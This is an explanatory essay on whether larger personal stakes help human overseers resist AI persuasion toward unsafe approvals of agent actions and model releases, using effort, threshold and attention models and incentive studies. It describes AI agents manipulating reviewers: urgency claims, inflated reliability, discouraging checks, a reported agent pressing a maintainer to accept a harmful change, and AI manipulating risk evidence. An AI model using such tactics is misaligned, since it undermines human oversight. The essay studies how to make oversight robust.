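# Do higher stakes make human overseers harder to persuade into unsafe approvals?

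## What reviewers are asked to approve, and what counts as a stake

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. One common form is approval, in which a person, called the reviewer or overseer, decides whether something may go ahead. For example, an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser) stops before a step and asks for permission. Similarly, a company that has trained a new model asks a handful of senior people whether to release it.

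Human review is only useful if the reviewer can refuse a persuasive request. Agents explain why they want to run a command, developers write long arguments that their models are safe, and either may become persuasion, which means changing the reviewer's judgment by arguments, framing or social pressure, whether honest or deceptive. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government-backed body that evaluates AI models, describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent pressed a real software maintainer to accept a harmful change and a human reviewer caught it. This single case doesn't show whether having more to lose would have made the reviewer more or less likely to catch the problem.

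A reviewer whose bonus or reputation depends on a decision has a reason to open the file instead of skimming the summary. But the same reviewer may freeze, pass the decision to a manager, or block everything unfamiliar because a delay is easier to explain than a disaster. Someone who cannot read a shell command will not judge it any better if offered a thousand pounds. A stake can also push a reviewer to approve, if a missed deadline would hurt them more than a data leak would.

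### Approving actions and approving releases

Some reviewers are asked to approve single actions, as when a coding agent asks a developer for permission to run a command, change a file or send data somewhere. Agents that make payments raise the same kind of request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions every day, often in the middle of a project, and users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) stresses that the overseer is also the user, who wants the task finished, would need a task expert's knowledge to judge each step, and is prone to "approval fatigue".

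A real check also takes time and mental effort. A developer who gets 200 prompts in a day and takes one minute to check each would spend three hours and twenty minutes on checking, which is more than most people would accept from a tool they use to save time.

Partly for this reason, developers have begun to automate routine approvals. In August 2026 Anthropic started making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, after which the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to manual approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action in a long chain as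 impossible and similarly reserves human decisions for defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. If this continues, action reviewers will probably see fewer requests, and a larger share of those will be dangerous.

Release decisions work very differently. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues search the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model in between. When outside reviewers take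 part, the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Approval can come in stages, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Test results inform the decision but don't settle it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes determining whether a model has reached a risk threshold as partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company then documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

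A release reviewer has weeks to decide, while an action reviewer has seconds, but the release reviewer mostly reads the developer's own case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would rise to the level of a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case argues for approval, so even if it is honest, somebody still has to judge it, and checking the evidence behind it may get harder. Anthropic warns that once AI can automate large parts of research, AI systems might produce much of the analysis that risk assessments rest on, and might be able to manipulate that evidence.

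Reviewers also differ in how much they learn afterwards about whether they were right. An action reviewer who blocks a harmless command often finds out within minutes because the work stalls, but one who approves a command that leaks a password may never find out. A release reviewer sees only a handful of outcomes in a career, some of them years late, and never sees what an unreleased model would have done.

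Whether reviewers find out if they were right probably matters a good deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who learned after each conversation whether their final answer was right came to trust a consistently wrong assistant only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, and a consistently right one did no better, at 38%. Neither kind of reviewer can count on getting the feedback that protected people in this experiment.

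### Harm, money and reputation

"High stakes" can mean potential harm to others, or a risk to the decision-maker's own money, or to their reputation or career. A task can involve very great potential harm to others while putting almost nothing of the decision-maker's own at risk.

A contractor paid by the hour might approve an agent's request to delete old records from a hospital's booking system. If the agent has picked the wrong records, patients miss appointments. The contractor earns the same wage either way, and keeps the same reputation unless somebody traces the approval back. The mistake harms patients directly, but it affects the contractor only through a pay rule, a log that names reviewers, or an investigation, and often nobody has set these up.

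The stake that matters for whether reviewers resist bad arguments is what they personally could gain or lose in money, reputation or career. Harm to others may also move a conscientious reviewer. OpenAI counts a risk as severe if, for instance, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and most people would take that seriously. But concern for strangers is a different motive from fear of losing one's job, and an employer can adjust only the second.

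Some tests of reviewers involve neither possible harm nor a clear risk to the reviewer's standing. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent in a purpose-built environment, away from their own projects. At one point, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing dangerous, so nobody could come to harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, so they had no particular reason to think their standing depended on that one prompt. Such a study's findings about inattention apply to people with next to nothing to lose, so we can't use them to infer how the same people would act if their own customers' data were at risk.

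A developer running an agent on a personal project has a direct stake in avoiding harm, because a bad command destroys their own work. But stopping to check also takes the developer's time, and that delay is certain and immediate, while losing work is rare.

One person can have conflicting stakes in a release decision. An executive who approves a model that later causes a disaster loses their reputation and perhaps their career. The same executive may hold shares that gain value from a successful launch, and has colleagues who have worked on the model for months. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address some of these incentives. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers with "reputational and other incentives"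 that make candour likely, which excludes, for example, teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The policy thus removes a financial reason to approve and relies on reputation to encourage honesty. Anthropic calls the whole practice an experiment. The restrictions apply only to outside reviewers, while the two people who make the final decision work for the company.

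### A thousand requests

Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a reviewer and 20 of them are unsafe. The base rate, meaning the share of requests that are unsafe, is then 2%. The reviewer can err by approving an unsafe request (an *unsafe approval*) or by blocking a safe one (a *wrongful block*). The figures below are invented to show how these mistakes trade off.

| Reviewer | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, approved | Safe, blocked | Safe, approved |
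|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 22 | 958 |
| Stricter threshold | 16 | 4 | 121 | 859 |
| Higher sensitivity | 16 | 4 | 22 | 958 |

Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells unsafe requests from safe ones. The threshold is how likely harm must seem before the reviewer blocks a request. Psychologists usually separate the two with signal detection theory, in which each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be placed on a scale. Impressions of safe requests form a bell curve around zero, and impressions of unsafe ones form an equally wide curve around a higher average. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The table's ordinary and stricter reviewers both have a *d′* of 2. If they know the base rate, the ordinary reviewer blocks once harm seems about 13% likely, and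 the stricter one at about 3%. The reviewer in the bottom row has a *d′* of 2.84 and blocks at about 10%.

The bottom two reviewers each made four unsafe approvals, but one is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, while the other has only become more suspicious and made 99 extra wrongful blocks. The stricter reviewer blocks roughly sixteen more safe requests for every additional unsafe one caught. That may be worthwhile if the unsafe request would have wiped a production database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. A claim that higher stakes "make reviewers safer" therefore needs counts of both unsafe approvals and wrongful blocks to support it.

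The share of correct decisions is an even worse measure. A reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time, more often than the ordinary reviewer (96.8%), the stricter one (87.5%) or even the sharper one (97.4%). At this base rate, a bonus for overall accuracy would reward reviewers for approving everything.

The share of a reviewer's blocks that are justified depends on how many requests are unsafe. With 20 unsafe requests in 1,000, only about 31% of the ordinary reviewer's blocks are justified. If an automated filter had already removed most of the harmless requests, so that 200 in 1,000 were unsafe, about 85% would be justified. Colleagues would think much better of the reviewer's judgment, even though the reviewer's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones and threshold for blocking had not changed.

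### What direct evidence would look like

In a direct test, experimenters would give reviewers a series of requests whose correct answers are known, have an AI argue for approving some unsafe ones, and randomly assign how much each reviewer stands to gain or lose. Random assignment is essential because people in high-stakes posts tend to differ from others in training, experience and tools. Comparing senior security engineers with casual users, for example, would reveal little about the effect of the stake itself. The experimenters would have to count wrongful blocks as well as unsafe approvals, for the reasons in the table.

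Existing studies each supply part of this. Jones and colleagues study a persuasive AI that talks with each participant for up to five minutes and sometimes argues for a falsehood. Their experiments vary the assistant's track record, the feedback, whether the advice comes from a conversation or a bare hint, and whether it comes from a machine or a person, but not what the participant stands to win or lose. Participants answer questions on topics such as physics and probability, where a mistake hurts nobody.

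Other experiments vary the reward without pressuring people to approve. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared incentive schemes among 180 people who made decisions with AI advice. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance (following AI advice when it is wrong), while static ones led people to chase the reward in ways that hurt their performance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) added a bonus for accuracy to a rating task and found no gain in overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, though the bonus seemed to help on harder items. The assisted rounds with a bonus ran a week after the unassisted one, so that comparison is less well controlled than if they had run at the same time.

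*Confirmation bias* (2025) comes close in another respect, because its participants had to work out whether an AI assistant was right or wrong. The experimenters told everyone that an AI would later imitate their methods, and that people whose methods raised its accuracy by at least 10% would join a pool of "super-contributors" for exclusive future studies. Only one group also heard about a £6 bonus. This design neatly separates the effect of knowing about the money from that of the small reputational reward, which was the same for every group. However, £6 is a much smaller stake than a career.

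None of these participants was approving an agent's action or a model's release, and none could lose a job over the answer. Most of the evidence on how personal stakes affect reviewers therefore comes from related tasks, such as taking advice, resisting group pressure, searching for rare faults and auditing accounts. How well that evidence applies depends on how closely each task resembles either kind of approval.

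## How a stake acts on a reviewer: more checking or a stricter threshold

A reviewer with more to lose might check requests that they would otherwise have approved without checking, or they might check no more than before and block on weaker suspicion. Each response can be described by a simple mathematical model that assumes a rational reviewer, who does whatever leaves them best off on average. Real reviewers aren't like that, but the models still show where a larger stake would fail even with a rational reviewer.

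### When a check is worth the effort

*When Thinking Pays Off* models checking as a tradeoff between accuracy and effort. An AI offers an answer, such as "this command is safe", and the reviewer either accepts it or works out an answer alone. A correct final decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one incurs a penalty β, and λ represents the time and mental effort of working alone. P_AI is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the AI is right, and P_H is the probability that the reviewer is right after working alone.

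On average, accepting the AI's answer is worth

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

and working alone is worth

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

The gap between a right decision and a wrong one is γ + β, so that sum is the reviewer's stake. The reviewer accepts if accepting is worth at least as much as working alone, which rearranges to

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If checking took no effort, the reviewer would follow whichever was more reliable, their own judgment or the AI's. Because it does take effort, a perfectly rational reviewer will accept advice from an AI they know to be less reliable than they are, as long as the gap in reliability is smaller than λ/(γ + β).

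Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time when working alone, and a check costs them 30 cents' worth of time and trouble. With a stake of $1, a check is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of being right by more than 30 percentage points, so they accept the word of any AI they believe to be at least 60% reliable. With a stake of $10, the check needs to add only three points, so they accept an AI's word without checking only if they believe it to be at least 87% reliable. That is almost all of the benefit, since a stake of $1,000 would raise the cutoff only to just under 90%.

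The model assumes that the AI reports its confidence accurately and that the reviewer is right to trust it. Persuasion can break that assumption, because P_AI is only what the reviewer believes about the AI's accuracy. Suppose an agent is right about safety 70% of the time but has persuaded the reviewer that it is right 95% of the time. A higher stake can overcome a reviewer's reluctance to make an effort, but this reviewer thinks that working alone would make the decision worse, so no stake is large enough to prompt a check. At a stake of $10, they pass up $2 worth of accuracy to save 30 cents of effort, and at $1,000 they pass up $200 worth.

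In one respect a larger stake makes misplaced trust harder to shift. The same paper proposes a bonus, θ, for people who work alone and get the answer right. With the bonus, the reviewer accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

A bonus of 33 cents cancels the effort cost in the example above, whatever the stake. But the reviewer who believes the AI is 95% reliable needs more, because they expect to be five percentage points less accurate working alone. The bonus they need rises with the stake, from about 39 cents at $1 to 89 cents at $10 and $5.89 at $100. A higher stake therefore makes them more reluctant to set aside the advice of an AI they wrongly trust.

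P_H is also a belief, at least when the reviewer is deciding whether to check. An agent can therefore discourage a check by persuading the reviewer that the question is too technical for them, without saying anything about its own reliability.

### If a check corrects the AI's answer

The conclusion that no stake is ever large enough depends on the model's assumption that a reviewer who works alone discards the AI's answer. That assumption fits routine approvals poorly. If 98% of an agent's requests are safe, it implies that a reviewer who is 90% accurate alone would never have reason to read one, even if the agent never argued for anything. But someone who reads a command still knows that most commands are harmless, and looks for signs that this one is an exception.

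Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model checking in this second way. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a person who makes an effort catches the error with some probability that rises with the effort. When the AI is right, the check does no harm. A check that caught every error would then be worth p times the stake, so a large enough stake always buys one. How large depends on how often the reviewer thinks the AI is wrong:

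| Believed chance that the AI is wrong | Stake that justifies a 30-cent check |
|---|---|
| 40% | $0.75 |
| 5% | $6 |
| 2% | $15 |
| 0.1% | $300 |

Here persuasion raises the stake needed to make a reviewer check, but a large enough stake still works. An argument that raises the reviewer's estimate of the AI's reliability from 60% to 95% makes the necessary stake eight times as large. This is much less bleak than the earlier result, though a fixed budget for bonuses may not cover the increase.

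The table also shows why genuine improvement in AI makes overseers more expensive to motivate. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any formula that bases pay only on accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that organisations may have to spend more on motivating overseers as their AI gets better. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by planting known errors among the real cases, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails by itself.

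Real approvals probably lie between the two models. Reading a command mostly adds to what the reviewer already knows, but reviewers who look closely sometimes block a safe request, so a check can also do harm. A release reviewer who sets aside the developer's risk report and forms an independent view is closer to the person working alone.

### How likely harm must seem before a block

Now suppose that the reviewer has finished checking and is still unsure. They think the request is harmful with probability p. An unsafe approval would cost them L, and a wrongful block would cost them B. Approving has an expected cost of p × L and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, so the reviewer should block when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B. In other words, they should block when

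p > B/(B + L).

The threshold is 10% if an unsafe approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, and 6.25% if it is 15 times as bad. The rule has a long history in medicine, where doctors must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, in which the threshold depends on the benefit of treating a sick patient relative to the harm of treating a healthy one.

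The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about automated classifiers, noting that multiplying every cost by the same positive number is like switching to a different currency. So if the stakes of every decision rise tenfold in both directions, a reviewer should block exactly the same requests as before.

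This matters because raising the stakes of a task often makes wrong refusals worse as well as wrong approvals. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 by annoying the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once fraud seems about 15% likely, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. The threshold falls to 2.1% for $10,000 but only to 2.0% for $100,000, because the forgone profit grows along with the possible loss.

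For a human reviewer, L and B cover whatever the reviewer cares about. If the contractor who approves deletions from a hospital's booking system cared only about their own position, and nobody would ever trace a mistake to them, L would be zero. B would be slightly positive, because blocking brings complaints. Their threshold would then be 100%, and they would approve everything. A penalty for unsafe approvals would lower the threshold, and a bonus for handling requests quickly would raise it again.

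In the table of 1,000 requests, the invented ordinary reviewer behaves as if an unsafe approval were between six and seven times as bad as a wrongful block, and the invented stricter reviewer behaves as if it were about 35 times as bad. L would therefore have to rise roughly fivefold, with B unchanged, to make the ordinary reviewer that strict.

### An argument against a threshold

The threshold model also lets us work out when a persuasive argument succeeds, and the calculation is easiest in odds. Say that one request in 20 of a certain kind is harmful, so the odds of harm are 1 to 19. The reviewer notices something unusual that is four times as likely in a harmful request as in a safe one. This raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. The agent then explains why the unusual feature is harmless, and the reviewer finds this convincing enough to divide the odds by three. The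 odds fall to 4 to 57, a probability of about 6.6%.

| What the reviewer has taken into account | Probability of harm | L is 9 times B (block above 10%) | L is 15 times B (block above 6.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence only | 17% | Block | Block |
| Argument that divides the odds by 3 | 6.6% | Approve | Block |
| Argument that divides the odds by 4 | 5% | Approve | Approve |

Raising L, the penalty for an unsafe approval, from 9 to 15 times B, the penalty for a wrongful block, is enough for the reviewer to reject the weaker argument. A slightly better argument still gets the request approved unless L is more than 19 times B. In general, if L doubles while B stays the same, an argument has to be twice as strong to get the same request approved.

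The higher stake hasn't made the reviewer any better at spotting a bad argument, though. In this model, the stake doesn't affect how convincing an argument seems, and the reviewer treats a truthful explanation that divides the odds of harm by three the same as a deceptive one with that effect. If such explanations deserved the weight the reviewer gives them, about 93 of every 100 requests blocked at an estimated risk of 6.6% would have been safe.

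An agent can also try to raise the threshold. If it persuades the reviewer that a delay would be twice as bad as they had thought, the ratio drops from 15 to 7.5, the threshold rises to about 12%, and the weaker argument succeeds. Claims of urgency work this way, and they needn't include any false statement about whether the request is safe.

A good deal of research finds that people adjust their thresholds too little when payoffs or base rates change. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes this as "sluggish beta", after the letter psychologists use for the threshold (unrelated to the penalty β above). Researchers have found it in visual inspection, the reading of dental images, quality control and military target detection. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the threshold in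 signal detection theory as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an impression must be under harm than under safety before the person responds. In the worked case, the best threshold is 2.1 when L is nine times B and 1.3 when L is 15 times B. A sluggish reviewer might lower the threshold only from 2.1 to 1.7. The oddity and the weaker argument together multiply the odds by 1.33, which is above 1.3 but below 1.7, so this reviewer would still approve.

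Thresholds can also shift when the payoffs stay the same. In the experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people whose AI assistant made recommendations needed less evidence before deciding than people with a different kind of assistant, although overall accuracy was similar.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not widely used the threshold model, because its thresholds seem implausibly different from the ones doctors apply. The thresholds may differ partly because doctors and patients weigh the harms of treatment differently from the harms of disease. If reviewers do something similar, an employer can't infer their thresholds from a pay scheme.

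### Choosing how much attention to pay

So far we have treated a check as something the reviewer either does or doesn't do. In practice they can skim a request, read it properly or spend an afternoon on it. Economists model this with rational inattention, the theory that people give something more attention until any more would not be worth the effort. An extra minute is valuable if it might change the decision, and more so if a wrong decision would lead to a larger loss. Reviewers should therefore spend more time checking when the stake is larger, though each extra dollar at stake usually adds less time than the one before.

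On this view, some mistakes are not worth avoiding. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test for whether a person's pattern of mistakes fits such a trade-off. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, applied it in the laboratory. They showed 52 people screens of 100 balls and asked whether 49 or 51 of them were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have got every answer right by counting. A correct answer earned a chance of winning $40. Raising that chance from 5% to 95% increased accuracy from 67% to 75%.

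So people responded to the stake, and 81% of them showed no significant departure from the general theory. But they responded more weakly than its most widely used version predicts, and they differed a great deal. Some were nearly always right even for the smallest reward, while others were close to guessing even for the largest. The same bonus might therefore make one reviewer much more accurate and have little effect on another.

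The theory also predicts that people stop looking once they are confident enough. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 people by varying how likely one answer was from the start, from 50% to 85%. They used each person's choices at 50% to predict when that person would stop looking. About 30% of those predicted to stop always picked the likelier answer, compared with at most 13% of the others. This difference fits the theory, but most people predicted to stop still sometimes chose the less likely answer, which suggests that they kept looking. Real reviewers may be slightly less prone to stop checking than the theory predicts.

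Confidence that comes from an AI's advice can have the same effect, and this isn't always harmful. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a rational person who hears the advice before deciding how much to investigate. If there are only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, the advice never makes the final decision worse on average, even if the person investigates less because of it. If there are three or more, the advice can make the decision worse on average. The paper's example is a treatment that helps mildly ill patients a little and severely ill ones a lot, but harms a third group. Advice can leave the doctor sure enough to skip a test that would have been worth doing. A command that might be safe, careless or catastrophic poses a similar problem. These results assume that the person knows exactly how reliable the advice is, which a deceptive agent would try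 to prevent.

A very large penalty can reduce checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) is about AI agents deciding whether to verify stored information before using it, but its reasoning applies equally well to people. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose 5% of requests are harmful, a check costs 30 cents and is right 90% of the time, and any block costs the reviewer $10. If the penalty for an unsafe approval is below about $38, the reviewer does best to approve without checking. Between $38 and about $1,660, they should check. Above that, they should block without checking, because even a reassuring check leaves a 0.6% chance of harm, and with a penalty that large, the risk is worse than a certain loss of $10. A perfectly reliable check would remove the upper limit, provided it cost less than $9.50.

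### What each model predicts

The effort model and the threshold model predict different results for the same change in stakes. The effort model's predictions assume that the reviewer judges better than the AI and knows it.

| Change | Effort model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error cost ten times as much | More checks and higher sensitivity | No change |
| Only unsafe approvals cost more | More checks and higher sensitivity | Fewer unsafe approvals, more wrongful blocks, same sensitivity |
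| Only wrongful blocks cost more | More checks and higher sensitivity | More unsafe approvals, fewer wrongful blocks, same sensitivity |

An experimenter could therefore distinguish more checking from a stricter threshold by using two groups of reviewers. One group would have the penalties for unsafe approvals and for blocking safe requests multiplied equally, while the other would have only the penalty for unsafe approvals multiplied. If the first group becomes more accurate, its reviewers are checking more. If only the second group changes, and it blocks more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones, the higher stake has made its threshold stricter.

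If a persuasive AI has convinced reviewers that it is more reliable than they are, a larger stake should have no effect on those who see checking as a replacement for the AI's answer, and should affect those who see it as a correction only if the stake is much larger. A stricter threshold should stop weak arguments and let strong ones through, whether or not they are true. Under rational inattention, time spent per request should rise gradually with the stake, mostly on requests the reviewer is unsure about, and then collapse once the penalty is so heavy that no check could make approval worth the risk.

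## Whether trying harder makes judgments more accurate

In the effort model, a stake can make a reviewer check a request, but it can't raise P_H, the accuracy they reach by working alone. If someone studies a request for ten minutes and still can't tell whether it is safe, a stake that makes them spend those ten minutes achieves little. The benefit of a stake therefore depends on how much accuracy people gain from extra effort, and most of the evidence on that comes from experiments that pay people to solve problems with known answers.

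### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large rewards remove some well-known errors of reasoning. The participants were 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover a bonus large enough to matter to them. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee, then two questions of another kind with a bonus for each right answer. The bonus was either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130), slightly more than the median student earned in a month. The experimenters assigned the bonus size at random, but the questions without a bonus always came first, so comparisons with that round are less reliable.

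The questions covered four kinds of error. One is base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is in the first place. Students read that 1% of 40-year-old women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. They then estimated how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The answer is about 7.8%, because there are so many more healthy women that most positive results come from them, but people tend to give a much higher figure. A reviewer who reads alerts from an automated scanner faces the same kind of problem. Students also answered a question with the facts presented as counts of people, with a diagram.

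A card puzzle tested contingent thinking, which is reasoning about what would follow if something were true. A friend says that in his deck, every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student must turn over only those that could help show whether he is lying. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card. A common mistake is to turn over the green card, which can't prove him wrong whatever is on the back. In an easier version with the same logic, the student is enforcing the drinking age in a bar, and the cards show beer, soda, 16 and 25.

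The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but 10 comes to mind first.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Right with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) | Largest gain consistent with the data |
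|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, as percentages | 47% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, as counts | 52% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Card puzzle, bar | 28% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant.

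The fourth error was anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The computer used each student's phone number and year of birth to produce a number near either 20 or 80. The student then said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave an exact estimate. Raising the arbitrary number by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 minutes with the small bonus and 5.1 minutes with the large one, even though students offered the large bonus spent 24% longer on the question.

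Across all the tasks, the large bonus made people take about 40% longer, but their performance improved little. The 68 researchers and students who forecast the results had expected far more. They knew how people had done without pay, and on average they predicted that performance would rise by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. They correctly predicted that the errors would not disappear.

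Enke and colleagues also found that, among people offered the same bonus, each extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. This probably understates how much extra time helps, since people who are stuck also take longer. Still, the students don't seem to have known they were stuck. They rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where 61% of the answers were wrong. The size of the bonus barely changed their confidence, and a reviewer who feels that sure has little reason to keep checking.

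The results don't rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on the easier versions of the puzzles, which would be large enough to matter to anyone running an approval process. On the abstract versions, however, only very small gains remain possible.

### Labour and capital

A better chance of winning did make people more accurate in Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiment, where the only difficulty was tedium. The mammogram question requires knowledge as well as patience, because someone who has never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result is unlikely to work it out in five minutes.

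Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, built a general account on this difference. In the 74 experiments they reviewed, varying people's pay most often left average performance unchanged. To explain when pay does help, they borrowed two terms from the economics of production. Labour is the mental effort that pay can increase, and capital is what the person already has, such as knowledge, methods, rules of thumb and practice. The task determines how much of each a good answer requires. More labour helps if the person has the necessary capital and room to improve, but it does little if the task is so easy that everyone succeeds anyway or so hard that effort makes no difference.

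Pay therefore tends to help with clerical work, memorising and spotting typos, and does much less for problem-solving. In one of the experiments they describe, by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 internal controls that an auditor might look for in a company, such as keeping spoiled cheques on file. Those whose pay depended on their score later recalled 12.0 of the controls, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When the task was to pick the controls out of a longer list, pay made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8). Guessing can inflate scores on the second task, but the comparison suggests that a checklist might help a reviewer more than a bonus for remembering what to look for.

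Extra effort can also make judgments less accurate. In another of the experiments, people predicted which students had won honours, using a formula that they knew was right 70% of the time and hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid for each correct answer more often used their own judgment instead, and got 63% right. Similarly, a reviewer with a lot to lose might start overruling an automated filter that is more accurate than they are.

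Paying people often makes their results less variable even when the average stays the same, probably because fewer of them answer carelessly. An employer might value this more than a better average, since one careless approval can do more damage than many slightly mistaken ones.

Camerer and Hogarth collected their studies informally and invite readers to treat the paper as "an informed essay or collection of conjectures". Later statistical reviews disagree about how much pay improves performance overall. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) combined 116 studies of individual incentives and found an average gain of 0.32 standard deviations, which means a typical person with the incentive would outperform about 63% of those without it. The gain was larger for the quality of work than for the quantity, and only 0.19 standard deviations for less complex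 tasks. The smaller gain on less complex tasks is evidence against the idea that pay works best on simple work, unless the people doing the complex tasks mostly had the skills for them.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, gathered 1,568 estimates from economics and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. After the correction, incentives had zero or tiny effects on performance in field experiments and weak effects in the laboratory. If they are right, even tasks that depend mainly on effort may gain less from a bonus than the 1999 review suggested.

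### Choking under pressure

A large stake can also make performance worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (first circulated in 2005, published in a journal in 2009), reports the best-known experiments on money and choking. In rural India, 87 people each played six games of memory, dexterity and problem-solving. Players were randomly assigned a top prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The average person in rural India spent about 495 rupees a month, so someone who did very well at all six games for the largest prize could earn roughly half a year's spending.

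Players reached the top level of performance in 25.6% of games with the smallest prize, 22.2% with the middle one and only 6.3% with the largest. The drop appeared even in games that mainly required concentration. When players had to recall the last three digits of a list, 43% reached the top level with the smallest prize and 21% with the largest. But each group had only about 29 people, and players offered the largest prize earned a significantly smaller share of their possible winnings than the other two groups in only three of the six games.

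The same researchers then gave 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two tasks, each with a top prize of either $30 or $300. With the larger prize, the students did worse at finding two numbers in a grid that added up to 10, but better when they only had to alternate between two keys as fast as possible. In a third experiment, 39 students in Chicago solved anagrams for 33 cents each. They solved an average of 1.16 out of every three anagrams when working privately and 0.67 in front of the group. The audience put their reputation at stake, but it may also have distracted them.

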